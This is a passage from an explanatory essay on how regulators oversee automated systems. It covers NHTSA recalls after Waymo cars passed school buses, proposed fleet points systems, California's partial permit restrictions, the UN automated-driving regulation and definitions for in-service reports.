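NHTSA's main power over a driverless fleet is the recall. Software recalls no longer involve a visit to a garage, and Waymo had finished correcting its cars 23 days before it filed the school-bus recall. The filing still has some value because it puts a dated account of the fault on the public record and gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check. NHTSA was slow to check it, though. The agency opened its first investigation in October 2025, within a month of the first known event. But it did not open its query into whether the remedy had worked until almost a year after the last car received it, and Waymo kept operating near schools during that time.

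The NTSB investigates more deeply but has no enforcement power (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Its recommendations do influence many transport companies. Koopman expects the final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months. He also lists several older NTSB recommendations on automated vehicles for which the NTSB judged NHTSA's response unacceptable.

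Nobody in Austin had the authority to make Waymo pause its service. The school district had the best evidence, because its cameras had filmed the cars, but it could only ask. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and wouldn't suspend service in school districts. Koopman proposes a system like the points system for human drivers, in which repeated violations would automatically force a fleet to stop operating or avoid the conditions where they occur. A fleet drives far more than any person, so the points would have to account for mileage, or a large safe fleet would lose its licence before a small dangerous one.

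California has moved towards narrower restrictions of this sort. In 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. Rules that the state adopted in April 2026 let the department restrict part of a fleet's operations instead, and in November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways while leaving them on city streets. Narrower restrictions also let a regulator act earlier, because barring cars from one kind of road requires less evidence than suspending a company's entire driverless operation. However, the car has to be able to recognise where a restriction applies. It can do this for freeways because they are marked on maps. Loading school buses aren't mapped, and a car that could reliably keep away from them would hardly need the restriction, so a ban would have to cover school hours or whole neighbourhoods.

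Market regulators have similar powers and longer experience, but they take most of their action against individual firms after the damage is done. The SEC issued its order against Knight more than 14 months after the accident. On the day, only the automatic limits and the firm's own staff could have helped. Intrusion detectors have no equivalent of a driving permit. Customers provide some oversight through their contracts and the option to switch suppliers, but they can't easily punish a supplier for attacks that nobody noticed.

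The new UN regulation on automated driving relies more on examining systems in advance. A manufacturer must document the case that its system is safe, show that its organisation can keep the system safe, and report on how the cars perform in service. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, authorities can withhold or withdraw approval. The US instead lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and intervenes when a defect appears.

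The usefulness of in-service reports depends on how they define a reportable event, which is why SAE objected to the draft's treatment of unsafe stops. California's utilities commission counts any stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help, wherever it happens. People outside Waymo know about the 1,593 stops in San Francisco that evening only because the commission uses this definition. Waymo complains that it includes stops where the help made no difference, which is probably true of some of the 1,593.
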